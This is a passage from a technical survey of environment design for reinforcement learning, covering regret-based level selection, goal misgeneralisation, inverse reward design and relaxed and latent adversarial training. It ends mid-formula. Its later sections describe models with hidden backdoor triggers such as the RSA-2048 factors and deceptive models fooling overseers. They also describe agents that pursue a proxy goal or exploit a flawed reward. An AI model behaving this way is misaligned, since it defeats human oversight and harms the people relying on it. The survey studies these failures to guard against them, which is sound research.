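Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, estimates the best return by training a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the one the designer cares about, the protagonist. The chooser, a third neural network, builds a maze by placing the agent, then the goal, then one block at a time. Both agents attempt the maze several times, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average. The antagonist and the chooser learn to raise this estimate, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

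If the maze has no solution, neither agent gets any reward and the chooser scores zero. If faster solutions get more reward, the antagonist does best in easy mazes, so the chooser does best by building the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve. As the protagonist improves, the chooser has to build harder mazes, which creates a curriculum without anyone designing it.

The researchers tested the agents zero-shot on mazes drawn by people, with five training runs and ten attempts per run. PAIRED agents solved 40% of attempts at a maze called Labyrinth and 18% at one called Maze. Agents trained against a worst-case chooser solved 10% and 0%, and agents trained with domain randomisation solved neither maze. In a second experiment, the chooser applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the worst-case chooser could use its full strength, it made the task unsolvable,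 and the robot's reward fell to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED kept the task solvable, and its policies performed better under new masses and frictions.

However, the antagonist is also a learner, so its return may be far from the best possible. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that this made PAIRED perform poorly on a car-racing task, where plain randomisation did better. The chooser settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, the tracks became easier over time, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on simple ones.

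### Level replay: keeping the best random levels

Prioritised level replay, introduced earlier in 2021, takes levels from a random generator and stores those that seem most useful for training. Before each episode, it either draws a new random level or replays a stored one, and it replays high-scoring levels more often. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes this as the opposite of PAIRED because it designs levels by selecting them instead of generating them.

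The original score was the average size of the errors in the agent's own predictions. During training, most agents learn a value function, which predicts the return they will get from where they are. A large error suggests there is something left to learn, but it isn't regret. Jiang and colleagues replaced it with two estimates that are closer:

- Positive value loss averages, over the steps of an episode, how much better things went than the agent predicted. It counts disappointments as zero.
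- Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level and subtracts the return it now predicts.

Neither needs a second agent. If the mouse once got 0.9 in a maze and now predicts 0.5, MaxMC puts its regret at 0.4.

They also made a counterintuitive change, which was to stop training the policy on new random levels. Their robust version plays those levels only to score them. The reason is a theoretical bound for the case where a regret-maximising chooser supplies a fraction p of the training levels and a random one supplies the rest. At equilibrium, the policy's worst-case regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns. When p is one half, that margin is the entire range, so the bound guarantees nothing. Learning only from replayed levels makes p equal to 1, which reduces the margin to zero.

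On mazes, both forms of replay did significantly better after 250 million steps than PAIRED had after 3 billion. For racing, the generator drew closed tracks from up to 12 control points. The team then tested the drivers on copies of 20 Formula 1 circuits, which are too intricate for 12 points to describe. The robust version of replay beat the original on these circuits with half as many policy updates. It also beat the previous best agent with less than 0.25% of the steps. The improvement is clear, although randomisation was already moderately successful because random tracks sometimes contain hairpins.

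### ACCEL: editing the best levels

A random generator creates each level without using the ones it has already produced. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends level replay by making small random edits to stored levels. It takes a level with a high score, adds or removes a few blocks or moves the goal, and stores the new version if its score is high enough. Over many edits, it can turn empty rooms into complicated mazes. It estimates regret in the same two ways as level replay.

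*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on eight hand-designed mazes. With MaxMC as the score, ACCEL agents solved the mazes in 86% of attempts and level replay agents in 83%, compared with 76% for domain randomisation. A learned generator that built each maze in full before the agent entered it reached only 34%, partly because its mazes were too similar.

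So selection and editing help, but their advantage over randomisation is about ten percentage points on average, much smaller than the gap Dennis and colleagues reported. The agents here trained for longer and with different settings, which seems to have helped randomisation.

### What do the estimates measure?

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, asked whether these methods train on high-regret levels. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which wheeled robots with laser range-finders cross cluttered maps, and checked how the scores related to the robots' success. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate but did not correlate with how much was left to learn. Positive value loss did only a little better.

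The agent could therefore already solve most of the stored levels. Averaged over training, agents succeeded in about 85% of attempts at levels stored by replay and 94% to 97% of attempts at levels stored by ACCEL. The median success rate was between 95% and 100%.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor predictions are to blame, because an agent that sees little of the map can't tell how well it is about to do. If the agent always gets 0.9 in some level but predicts 0.7 on average, MaxMC estimates its regret at 0.2, although the true regret is close to zero. If the agent has never solved a solvable level, its highest return there is 0, so MaxMC gives that level a score of zero or less, the same as for an impossible level. MaxMC therefore gives higher scores to levels where the agent succeeds but predicts too low a return than to solvable levels where it always fails.

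This seems to spoil the results. In JaxNav with several robots, none of the established methods beat domain randomisation. With one robot, all methods had similar average success across random solvable levels. The team tuned the learning algorithm for domain randomisation and reused those settings for every other method, which may have favoured randomisation a little. But they also tuned the replay and editing settings of the established methods, with more trial runs than they gave their own method.

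Their alternative doesn't estimate regret. If the agent solves a level with probability p, its learnability is

p × (1 − p)

The first factor is how often the agent has a success to learn from, and the second is how much room it has to improve. Learnability peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, and is only 0.03 when it succeeds 97% of the time. Sampling for learnability tests the agent on a large batch of random levels, trains it for a while on those with the highest learnability, and repeats. In JaxNav, it tested 5,000 levels at a time and kept 100, whose learnability averaged 0.22. The levels stored by replay and ACCEL averaged 0.01 or 0.02, hardly better than the 0.01 average for random levels.

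To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues sampled 10,000 solvable levels, found the ones where each agent did worst, and tested the agent on those levels again so that bad luck in the first round wouldn't count against it. This is conditional value at risk applied to success rates. Agents trained with sampling for learnability had the highest success rates on their worst levels, both in JaxNav and in the standard mazes, although most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes.

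Another result supports the original theory. The team gave a chooser the true failure rate in each level and allowed it only solvable levels, which comes close to using true regret. It did as well as sampling for learnability. When the team also allowed impossible levels, the chooser did poorly because it filled the training with them. Regret seems to be a good objective where it can be measured, which isn't possible in most environments.

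Learnability applies only where each attempt either succeeds or fails and the environment is deterministic, and measuring it requires extra play. It also gives zero to any level the agent has never solved, so, like MaxMC, it can't distinguish impossible levels from very hard ones. This matters for an agent that should prepare for conditions far from its current abilities.

### When regret cannot fall

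*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with true regret too, called regret stagnation. In its example, two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A right guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns −1. The best policy is to guess at random, which has an expected return of 0, so its regret is 1 in both mazes and more training can't reduce it. The level space also contains ordinary mazes, but regret there can't exceed 0.9, the reward for solving one, so the chooser keeps sending the agent to the T-mazes. The agent can therefore fully satisfy the minimax regret objective by guessing at random in the T-mazes, without ever learning to solve an ordinary maze.

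The same thing can happen on the warehouse floor of the earlier example, where the careful policy had the smallest largest regret. Add an ice rink, on which the fast and careful policies return 0 and staying put returns 60:

| Policy | Regret, dry | Regret, wet | Regret, power cut | Regret, ice rink | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Careful | 20 | 0 | 5 | 60 | 60 |
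| Staying put | 90 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

Fast and careful now tie at 60. The careful policy is still 50 better on a wet floor, but the objective no longer takes any notice. The chooser makes matters worse, because it scores most by sending either policy to the rink, so the robot stops practising on wet floors. (A robot that picked among its policies at random could get the largest regret below 60. The example assumes that it has to commit to one.)

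Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to play the game in rounds. After the first round, they fix the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the chooser used. They then remove those levels and play again on the rest, where the policy can change its behaviour only in situations it can distinguish from the earlier ones. Each round keeps the worst-case guarantee and either lowers the largest regret among the remaining levels or leaves it unchanged. In the floor example, this means setting the rink aside and comparing the policies on the other three conditions, where the careful policy wins as before.

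Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this with several stores of levels, one per round. They compared it with robust level replay, which they supplied with true regret so that bad estimates couldn't explain the outcome. In one game the agent pulls one of 64 levers, receiving 1 for the right lever and −1 for any other. The chooser may hide the answer, in which case these rewards are ten times as large. Blind guessing then returns about −9.7 on average, while the best possible return is 10, so the regret is about 19.7 and training can't reduce it. With the answer visible, the regret is never more than 2. Replay trained almost entirely on hidden answers, and its agent failed even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's agent did just as well as replay's when the answer was hidden, and always chose correctly when it was visible. On a simulated four-legged robot, where some levels demanded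 an arbitrary action that the robot couldn't know, ReMiDi scored 257 at ordinary walking and replay scored −50.

These environments were designed to contain regret that cannot be reduced, and Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They give two reasons. A single policy can often do well in every level, and the usual estimates of regret are so inaccurate that the chooser doesn't get stuck on the true maximum. Better estimates may therefore bring the problem out. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations each level can produce. The researchers could compute this exactly in their test environments, but it would be hard in a complicated simulator.

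### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

The guarantees so far hold only if training reaches an equilibrium, and with neural networks on both sides there is little reason to expect that. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, replace the chooser's network with a plain list of probabilities, one for each level in a fixed, finite set. If yᵢ is the probability of level i and sᵢ is its score, the chooser maximises

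Σ yᵢ sᵢ + α H(y)

where H is entropy, which is largest when the probabilities are equal, and α sets how much that counts. With α = 0.1, the chooser's best reply is to pick a level with a regret of 0.5 about 7.4 times as often as one with a regret of 0.3, where it would otherwise pick the worst level every time. This term gives the chooser's problem a single, well-behaved solution. If the chooser also learns much faster than the policy, the algorithm provably converges.

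It converges to something weaker than minimax regret. At some point in the run, small changes to the policy's weights would bring almost no improvement against the chooser's best reply, but a very different policy might still be better. The proof also requires the policy to give every action a minimum probability and the chooser to do the same for every level. The version that Monette and colleagues run relaxes several of these assumptions. It usually swaps new levels into the set, and it often scores them by a generalised form of learnability that the proof doesn't cover. It beat earlier methods in two of three environments. In standard mazes, where software can calculate the true regret, training with a chooser that used the true regret produced clearly the most robust policy on the hardest levels. This supports Rutherford and colleagues' conclusion that the regret estimates were at fault.

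Mead and colleagues proposed another estimate of regret, maximised negative advantage. At each step, it compares the return the agent went on to get with the highest return it predicted along the way. If an agent reaches a point from which it expects 0.8 but then gets lost and ends with nothing, the estimated regret is about 0.8, ignoring discounting. Positive value loss would count this shortfall as zero. Because the agent may be overoptimistic about impossible levels, they set the score to zero on any level where the agent has never succeeded, so this method overlooks the hardest solvable levels too.

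They also returned to learned generators with DEGen, which builds the maze while the agent explores it. The generator fills in squares only as they come into view, so it gets feedback on each part of the maze soon after placing it, instead of one score at the end. They tested everything in mazes with a locked door and a key. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, so the chooser has to find the few where the agent needs the key. The table gives average success on eight hand-designed mazes that all require the key, after training on mazes of three sizes.

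| Method | Score used to pick levels | Trained on 13 × 13 | Trained on 17 × 17 | Trained on 21 × 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | none | 52% | – | – |
| Sampling for learnability | learnability | 68% | – | – |
| Level replay | positive value loss | 3% | – | – |
| Level replay | MaxMC | 29% | – | – |
| Level replay | negative advantage | 84% | 77% | 43% |
| ACCEL | MaxMC | 72% | – | – |
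| ACCEL | negative advantage | 90% | 57% | 31% |
| DEGen | negative advantage | 93% | 78% | 80% |

Level replay did much worse than no selection at all when it used the older estimates. The new estimate nearly tripled the better of those scores. Random search has more trouble finding mazes that need the key as the grid grows, and by 21 × 21 only the learned generator still does well, though it takes about four times as long to train as replay. However, Mead and colleagues found that MaxMC worked better than the new estimate for replay and ACCEL in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where most random levels are impossible and many of the rest are hard.

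Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, drop estimates of return altogether and measure how much a level changes the agent. They let the agent make a trial update to its weights after playing a level, and score the level by the size of the change:

score = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / α

Here θ is the policy's weights, not a level, and α is the step size. The formula estimates the expected gain in return from an update. If the update moves the weights by α times the gradient of the return, that gain is roughly the gradient multiplied by the move, which equals the squared length of the move divided by α. Mastered levels and impossible ones both change the weights little, so both should score low.

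With the best and worst quarters of the results excluded, PACE averaged 96.4% in standard mazes, compared with 80.8% for the strongest of the older methods. Agents it trained on 15 × 15 mazes solved 72.3% of 51 × 51 mazes. In Craftax, a much richer game with several floors, enemies and long-term goals, its lead was smaller (0.694 against 0.618), and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare PACE with sampling for learnability, so it is unclear which is better. They also describe the calculation as idealised. It predicts the gain on the level the agent has just played, which may not carry over to other levels, and a noisy update can move the weights as far as a useful one.

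The task can vary along with the layout. XLand-Minigrid, which Rutherford's and Monette's teams both used, places the agent in four rooms with a goal and a set of rules about what happens when objects meet, which the agent has to work out by trial and error. The chooser picks from a database of three million combinations of rules and goals. Sampling for learnability beat replay and randomisation, and Monette and colleagues' method did considerably better still. This is closer to the varied rules of interaction that Zhang and colleagues consider necessary for general agents, but the chooser only selects from combinations that a program wrote beforehand. ACCEL was left out because it had no way to edit these combinations.

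### How large is the space, and who drew it?

Most of this evidence comes from small worlds. The standard maze is a 13 × 13 grid with up to 60 walls, in which the agent sees a 5 × 5 patch and can go forward or turn. JaxNav is more realistic, with continuous movement, limited acceleration and 11 × 11 metre maps that leave about as much clearance as a real robot-navigation contest does. Rutherford and colleagues infer from earlier work with a similar simulator that policies trained in JaxNav should transfer to real robots. Craftax is the most complex, but Monette and colleagues note that its random training levels come from the same distribution as its test levels. A high score on Craftax is therefore good evidence of learning but little evidence of how an agent would perform in out-of-distribution conditions.

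An adversary can find situations that people didn't specify, even in a small world. A 13 × 13 grid allows more than 10³⁰ arrangements of walls, and no designer has thought of more than a tiny fraction of them. Dennis and colleagues gave their adversary only blocks, a goal and a starting point, and it produced passages that resemble parts of a maze, which random placement almost never does. This is an improvement on a list of conditions, and it is why the agents could handle Labyrinth.

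But all those arrangements are grids with walls in them. The chooser can't flood the floor, add a second mouse or move the walls during an episode unless the simulator has a setting for it. The best choosers learned to build mazes with locked doors, where the agent needs a key, but only after Mead and colleagues had added keys and doors to the simulator. The Formula 1 result is a partial exception, because the drivers coped with circuits outside the space of training tracks, though the chooser never produced such a circuit. Jiang and colleagues warn against expecting robust zero-shot behaviour when the level space doesn't match the deployment environment well enough, and say that designing a suitable space can be very difficult.

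## Does preparing for rare situations keep an agent on the intended goal?

The level choosers of the last section look for mazes where a mouse does badly, usually because it lacks some skill. But an agent can also do badly in a new situation because it competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues made small changes to Procgen games to give the first demonstrations of deep reinforcement learning agents pursuing an unintended goal. In CoinRun, the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When the team moved it to random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as competently as before. In a maze game, an agent playing a mouse was trained with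 cheese always in the top right corner, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

Colour can mislead an agent as well as position. Another mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the inventory display.

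The reward was correct in all these games. In CoinRun, going right earned as much as getting the coin in every training level, and was apparently easier to learn. The agent may not have had just one wrong goal. Its value function gave high values near the end wall whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it went through all 114 times it got there and kept going right, away from the spot its value function rated highest.

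To distinguish this failure from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues test whether an agent pursuing some reward explains the behaviour better than an arbitrary fixed policy does. They count a case as goal misgeneralisation if the reward-seeking explanation is better and the return is low. In a small grid world, the test put the probability of being goal-directed at 99.99% both for a policy that walked to the goal's old location and for one that found the new location. The probability was 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

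They argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than incompetence. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that making an agent's skills more robust without correcting its goal could therefore make outcomes worse. The CoinRun agent learned to handle unfamiliar obstacles from Procgen's varied levels, but that variety gave it no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level. Varying the coin's position gave it one, and placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

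### Levels that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek and colleagues developed a theory of when this happens. A proxy goal is a reward function that favours much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but very different behaviour in some new ones. "Go to the corner" is a proxy for "get the cheese" if the cheese is usually in the corner.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal on that level is also optimal for the true goal. For example, if a mouse's true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to reach the corner of the maze, a level with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return on the true goal. If the cheese is in the middle of the maze, for instance, the mouse can go to the corner and stay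 there, which is optimal for the proxy but earns nothing on the true goal. Only C-distinguishing levels are sure to produce a training signal against at least one way of pursuing the proxy.

A change from training to deployment is dangerous when it makes distinguishing levels more common. Suppose these levels make up a share α of the training distribution and a larger share β of the deployment distribution. The risk is greatest when α is close to 0, and the damage is greatest when β is close to 1.

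### What each objective lets through

Training never finds the exact optimum, so the theory assumes that it stops at some policy within a tolerance ε of the best value. Returns lie between 0 and 1. The first theorem concerns average return over the training distribution:

If α ≤ ε, some policy within the tolerance is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, but its return on the true goal is more than βC below the best return.

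To prove this, consider a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere, in the way that does worst on the true goal. The policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. The remaining levels make up a share α of training, and it can lose at most 1 in each, so its average training loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

For example, suppose 1% of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, the best possible return is 0.9 in every maze, and an agent passes training if its average return is within 0.02 of the best. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets 0.9 in 99% of the mazes and nothing in the rest, so it averages 0.891. This is 0.009 below the best, so the mouse passes. In deployment, it gets nothing whenever the cheese is not in the corner.

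The second theorem replaces average return with minimax regret:

If a policy is within ε of the minimax regret optimum, its return on the true goal is within ε of the best return for every deployment distribution over the level space.

The mouse in the example now fails the test, because its regret is 0.9 in any maze where the cheese has moved, however rare such mazes are. The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level, so a single policy could be optimal in every level and the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is at most ε therefore has an average regret of at most ε over any mixture of levels, including the deployment distribution. This guarantee doesn't require knowing what the proxy goal is. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best return under every possible distribution must be within ε of the minimax regret optimum.

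The comparison slightly disadvantages average return, because the same ε is much stricter when it applies to the worst level. The first theorem shows that a bad policy can meet the ε threshold, but not that training will find such a policy. The second assumes that training has found a policy with almost no regret on any level, which is most of the difficulty.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything. The permitted shortfall grows by the difference between the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve over the level space and the smallest regret achievable in deployment. In the T-shaped mazes of the last section, where the mouse has to guess which arm holds the goal, no policy can get its maximum regret below 1. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes with no unavoidable regret, the permitted shortfall grows by 1. That is more than the best return in those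 mazes, 0.9, so the guarantee is empty. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement like Beukman's, which plays the regret game in rounds, could address this.

### Three grid worlds

To see what training produces in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three 13 × 13 grid worlds based on Langosco's games. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.00001 to 0.1, then tested the agents almost entirely on distinguishing levels. The last column of the table gives the share needed for agents trained with domain randomisation to reliably learn the intended goal.

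| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | about 10% |

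Below these shares, the randomised agents still did well in ordinary levels and collected plenty of proxy reward in the distinguishing ones, so they had the skills but pursued the wrong goal.

The team compared randomisation with robust level replay and with ACCEL, which also edits the levels it stores. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls or the mouse but not the cheese, so the methods that choose levels couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. They could only reuse or copy the rare distinguishing levels that the generator supplied.

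The researchers calculated regret in two ways. The sampled estimate, like MaxMC, started from the highest return recorded for the level. The exact version started from the best possible return, which software found in Keys and Chests by comparing 21,600 orders of collection. Both versions then subtracted the policy's actual average return, whereas MaxMC subtracts a predicted one. Using the actual return seems wise given what happened in CoinRun. A value function that predicts reward at the end of the level, with or without a coin, might predict a high return just where the agent is about to fail, and subtracting that prediction would hide the regret.

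Regret-based training mostly kept agents on the intended goal. The regret-based methods usually selected distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based version learned the intended goal when 1% of generated levels were distinguishing, while randomisation failed at that share. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Level replay with sampled regret was the least robust overall.

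In Keys and Chests, by contrast, ACCEL with sampled regret did worse than randomisation. Sampled regret is the gap between the highest return recorded on a level and the policy's average return. The agent is unlikely to do well by luck in a level with only three chests, so the highest recorded return stays well below the best possible one. Suppose the best possible return is 2.8, the highest recorded is 1.6 and the policy averages 1.5. The exact regret is 1.3, but the sampled estimate is 0.1. ACCEL then fills its store with copies of levels that only appear to have high regret, so its greater flexibility did more harm than good. Rutherford and colleagues had found similar problems with regret estimates in ordinary maze-solving, and here those problems left agents with the wrong goal.

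Longer training is a poor substitute for choosing levels well. In Cheese on a Dish, randomisation gradually overcame the problem at a share of 0.1%, but at lower shares it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. Choosing levels to minimise the agent's return worked even worse. In Cheese in the Corner, this method filled around 80% of its store with unsolvable mazes in most settings, and the agents it trained did badly even in ordinary levels.

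The thresholds in the table also depend on what is easy for the agent to learn. The researchers encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's observations and the cheese's only once, to make the dish more prominent. When they encoded each once, even randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. So a designer can't assume that 1% or 10% variation is safe for another task.

### Can the training process produce the right levels?

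These results depend on the agent being able to train in distinguishing levels once the chooser has identified them. The team showed how much this matters by letting ACCEL's edits move the cheese freely. ACCEL then prevented goal misgeneralisation even when the original generator produced no distinguishing levels.

This is encouraging because a designer only has to let the cheese's position vary, without guessing that the mouse will fixate on the corner. Listing what can move in a maze is much easier than predicting which wrong goal an agent will learn. But if the simulator always puts the cheese in the corner, searching won't reveal whether the mouse is after the cheese or the corner.

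Limited variation in training can keep an agent on the intended goal, but not reliably. When the generator placed the cheese only in a region around the corner, regret-based training led to the right behaviour across the whole maze in some cases but not others. The team also tested trained mice on 122 cheese positions in the same maze, and some mice still failed at certain positions.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI does, because a more capable chooser should be better at finding or building rare distinguishing levels. They also suggest that learned simulators could provide a wider range of levels. But if no level available before deployment is distinguishing, the agent needs some other protection, such as asking an expert when it meets something unfamiliar.

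### Is the reward right in those levels?

The grid worlds always gave the correct reward, wherever the cheese was. Designers of real systems usually write a reward with familiar situations in mind, so it may be wrong in rare ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which minimax regret could make worse. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for each gram of dirt it picks up, and in one rare room it could earn more by knocking over a plant and vacuuming up the soil. Under the written reward, a robot that cleans sensibly has high regret there. Randomisation would rarely put the robot in that room, but a regret-maximising chooser would send it there until it learned to knock over plants.

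Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a possible answer. It treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the environments the designer had in mind. Call the written reward r̃, the true reward r and the training environment M. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they tested them:

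P(r̃ | r, M) ∝ exp( k × the return, measured by r, of the behaviour that r̃ produces in M )

The number k measures how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. If two possible true rewards differ only in situations that never occur in M, the written reward provides no evidence for one over the other, and the agent should remain uncertain about which is correct.

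For example, a delivery robot might be trained in buildings that never contained a chemical spill. The written reward has no term for spills, so crossing one counts as 0. But the designer would have written the same reward if the true value were −10 or +10, so a robot that started out treating these three values as equally likely should still do so. Suppose a route through a spill is worth 5 before counting the spill, and a route around it is worth 3. The direct route is still worth 5 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward will drive through. A robot that plans for the worst of the three values compares −5 with 3 and goes around. The inference alone therefore doesn't make the robot avoid the spill, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine it with risk-averse planning.

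The robot must also recognise the spill as something new and consider at least one reward under which spills are bad. It might avoid a harmless new rug for the same reasons. Inverse reward design concerns which reward an agent should pursue, but a policy trained on a better reward could still pick up a proxy for it. The method therefore complements minimax regret but can't replace it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave to future work the development of training methods that treat the true goal as uncertain in the rare levels that distinguish it from a proxy.

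### Situations that an adversary can only describe

Some situations that would reveal an agent's goal are impossible to build before deployment, even with a perfect simulator and reward. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to train models for such situations. He wanted a model to behave at least "acceptably" in every situation, which is a narrower aim than performing well in all of them. An honest mistake is acceptable, but competent pursuit of a harmful goal is not.

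*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay that develops his proposal, explains how little a training record without failures proves. Suppose every failure rate seemed equally likely before training, and the model then behaved acceptably in N episodes. The chance of at least one failure in the next M episodes is M / (N + M + 1). After a million episodes without a failure, the chance of at least one in the next million is still 50%, even if deployment is exactly like training.

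Adversarial training improves on this by searching for failures, but a model can have failures that no search will find. The essay's example is a model that misbehaves only if its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a huge number whose factors nobody had published at the time. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to build the input. If somebody later publishes the factors, the model may encounter them in deployment. A model could also start misbehaving on a certain date.

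Christiano's solution is to let the adversary describe a situation without constructing it, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges how the model would behave in that situation, probably by examining its internal workings. Training penalises the model if the overseer judges that it would behave unacceptably. Christiano requires that it be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably under every allowed description, and that it be easy for the adversary to find a description that reveals unacceptable behaviour if one exists. The first condition excludes descriptions that assume the failure, such as an input that makes the model want to kill everyone.

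The essay suggests weighting descriptions by plausibility instead of drawing a strict boundary. For a description X, the adversary looks for a high value of

P(X occurs in deployment) × P(unacceptable behaviour | X occurs)

An impossible situation is then given no weight, however badly the model would behave in it. But the overseer needs a good model of the deployment distribution, which will be difficult to obtain, according to the essay. The overseer must also judge behaviour on inputs it can't produce, and a deceptive model might try to fool the overseer.

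Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) have since made a related idea practical in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, by letting the adversary alter a network's internal activations. If h is the first part of the network and g is the rest, the usual method trains the network to respond correctly to a slightly changed input, g(h(x + δ)). Latent adversarial training changes the activations instead, g(h(x) + δ), so the adversary can push the network towards a harmful internal state even when nobody knows which input would cause it. The team used this to remove trojans, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, without examples of the trigger. The method also defended against types of attack that they had left out of training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later variant that aims the changes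 at particular harmful behaviours, so somebody has to name those behaviours first.

These are good results for hidden triggers and attacks, but they don't show that the method would stop a mouse from learning to seek corners. It is also unclear whether any real input would produce the internal states that the adversary creates. Christiano had foreseen this difficulty. An adversary with too much control over a model's internals can make any model fail.

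The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, tries to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without finding an input that causes it. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to detect by sampling, but if they always occur together, it is 1%. One of ARC's methods approximates the activations in each layer by a bell-shaped distribution and calculates how that distribution changes from layer to layer. Training could then lower the estimated probability directly.

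When ARC published this work, it had not beaten importance sampling, which tests suspicious inputs more often than they would normally occur and then corrects for the oversampling. ARC also didn't know how to build the catastrophe detector the method requires. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* moved to a much simpler problem, estimating how often a language model's top choice for the next word or word fragment will be a particular rare one. Even a perfect estimate applies only to a specified distribution of inputs, so someone still has to predict what deployment will be like.

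## How can imagined situations be kept realistic?

Nothing inherently keeps an automatic search for difficult levels close to the conditions an agent will meet in use. If a simulator allows ice on every stretch of road, a regret-seeking adversary may put it everywhere. This wastes some of the training time, and the agent may also learn habits that suit those levels but work badly in ordinary ones.

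### Possible, likely, or true to the task

A "realistic" situation may be physically possible, likely at deployment, or consistent with what the task means. A situation can have some of these properties but not others. Programs that search for traffic accidents have produced cars that spin on the spot to hit the car under test, which no real car can do. A driver who deliberately rams other cars is physically possible but rare.

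Garcin and colleagues give an example of why imagined situations should preserve the task's meaning. In their grid mazes, green moss tends to be near the goal and orange lava far from it. The agent sees only adjacent squares, so it should search where there is moss and avoid lava. The same simulator can also produce mazes with the pattern reversed. Those mazes are solvable, but they belong to a different task, and an agent that trains equally on both kinds learns that moss doesn't help it find the goal.

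A designer can use physics to determine whether an imagined situation is possible. Judging how likely it is requires deployment records or a good estimate, and judging whether it fits the task requires knowing which patterns the agent should rely on.

### Learning the wrong odds

Suppose an agent comes to a bridge and can't tell whether it is safe. The reward for crossing is 1 if the bridge is safe and −3 if it isn't, and the reward for staying is 0. Crossing is therefore better on average only if more than 75% of bridges are safe. At deployment 90% are safe, so the average reward for crossing is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. If a training curriculum makes half the bridges unsafe, the average falls to 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. The agent learns to stay, and misses an average reward of 0.6 per bridge at deployment.

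Minimax regret doesn't avoid the problem. Staying at a safe bridge has a regret of 1, and crossing an unsafe one has a regret of 3. The policy with the smallest maximum regret therefore crosses a quarter of the time and earns only 0.15 on average at deployment.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this effect curriculum-induced covariate shift. The process that picks levels changes how often a hidden condition occurs, and the agent learns the changed odds. Their analysis also shows when the shift is harmless. Let τ be everything the agent has seen and done so far in the episode. The value of following policy π from there is

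V(π | τ) ∝ Σ over θ of P(θ) · P(τ | θ) · V(π | τ, θ)

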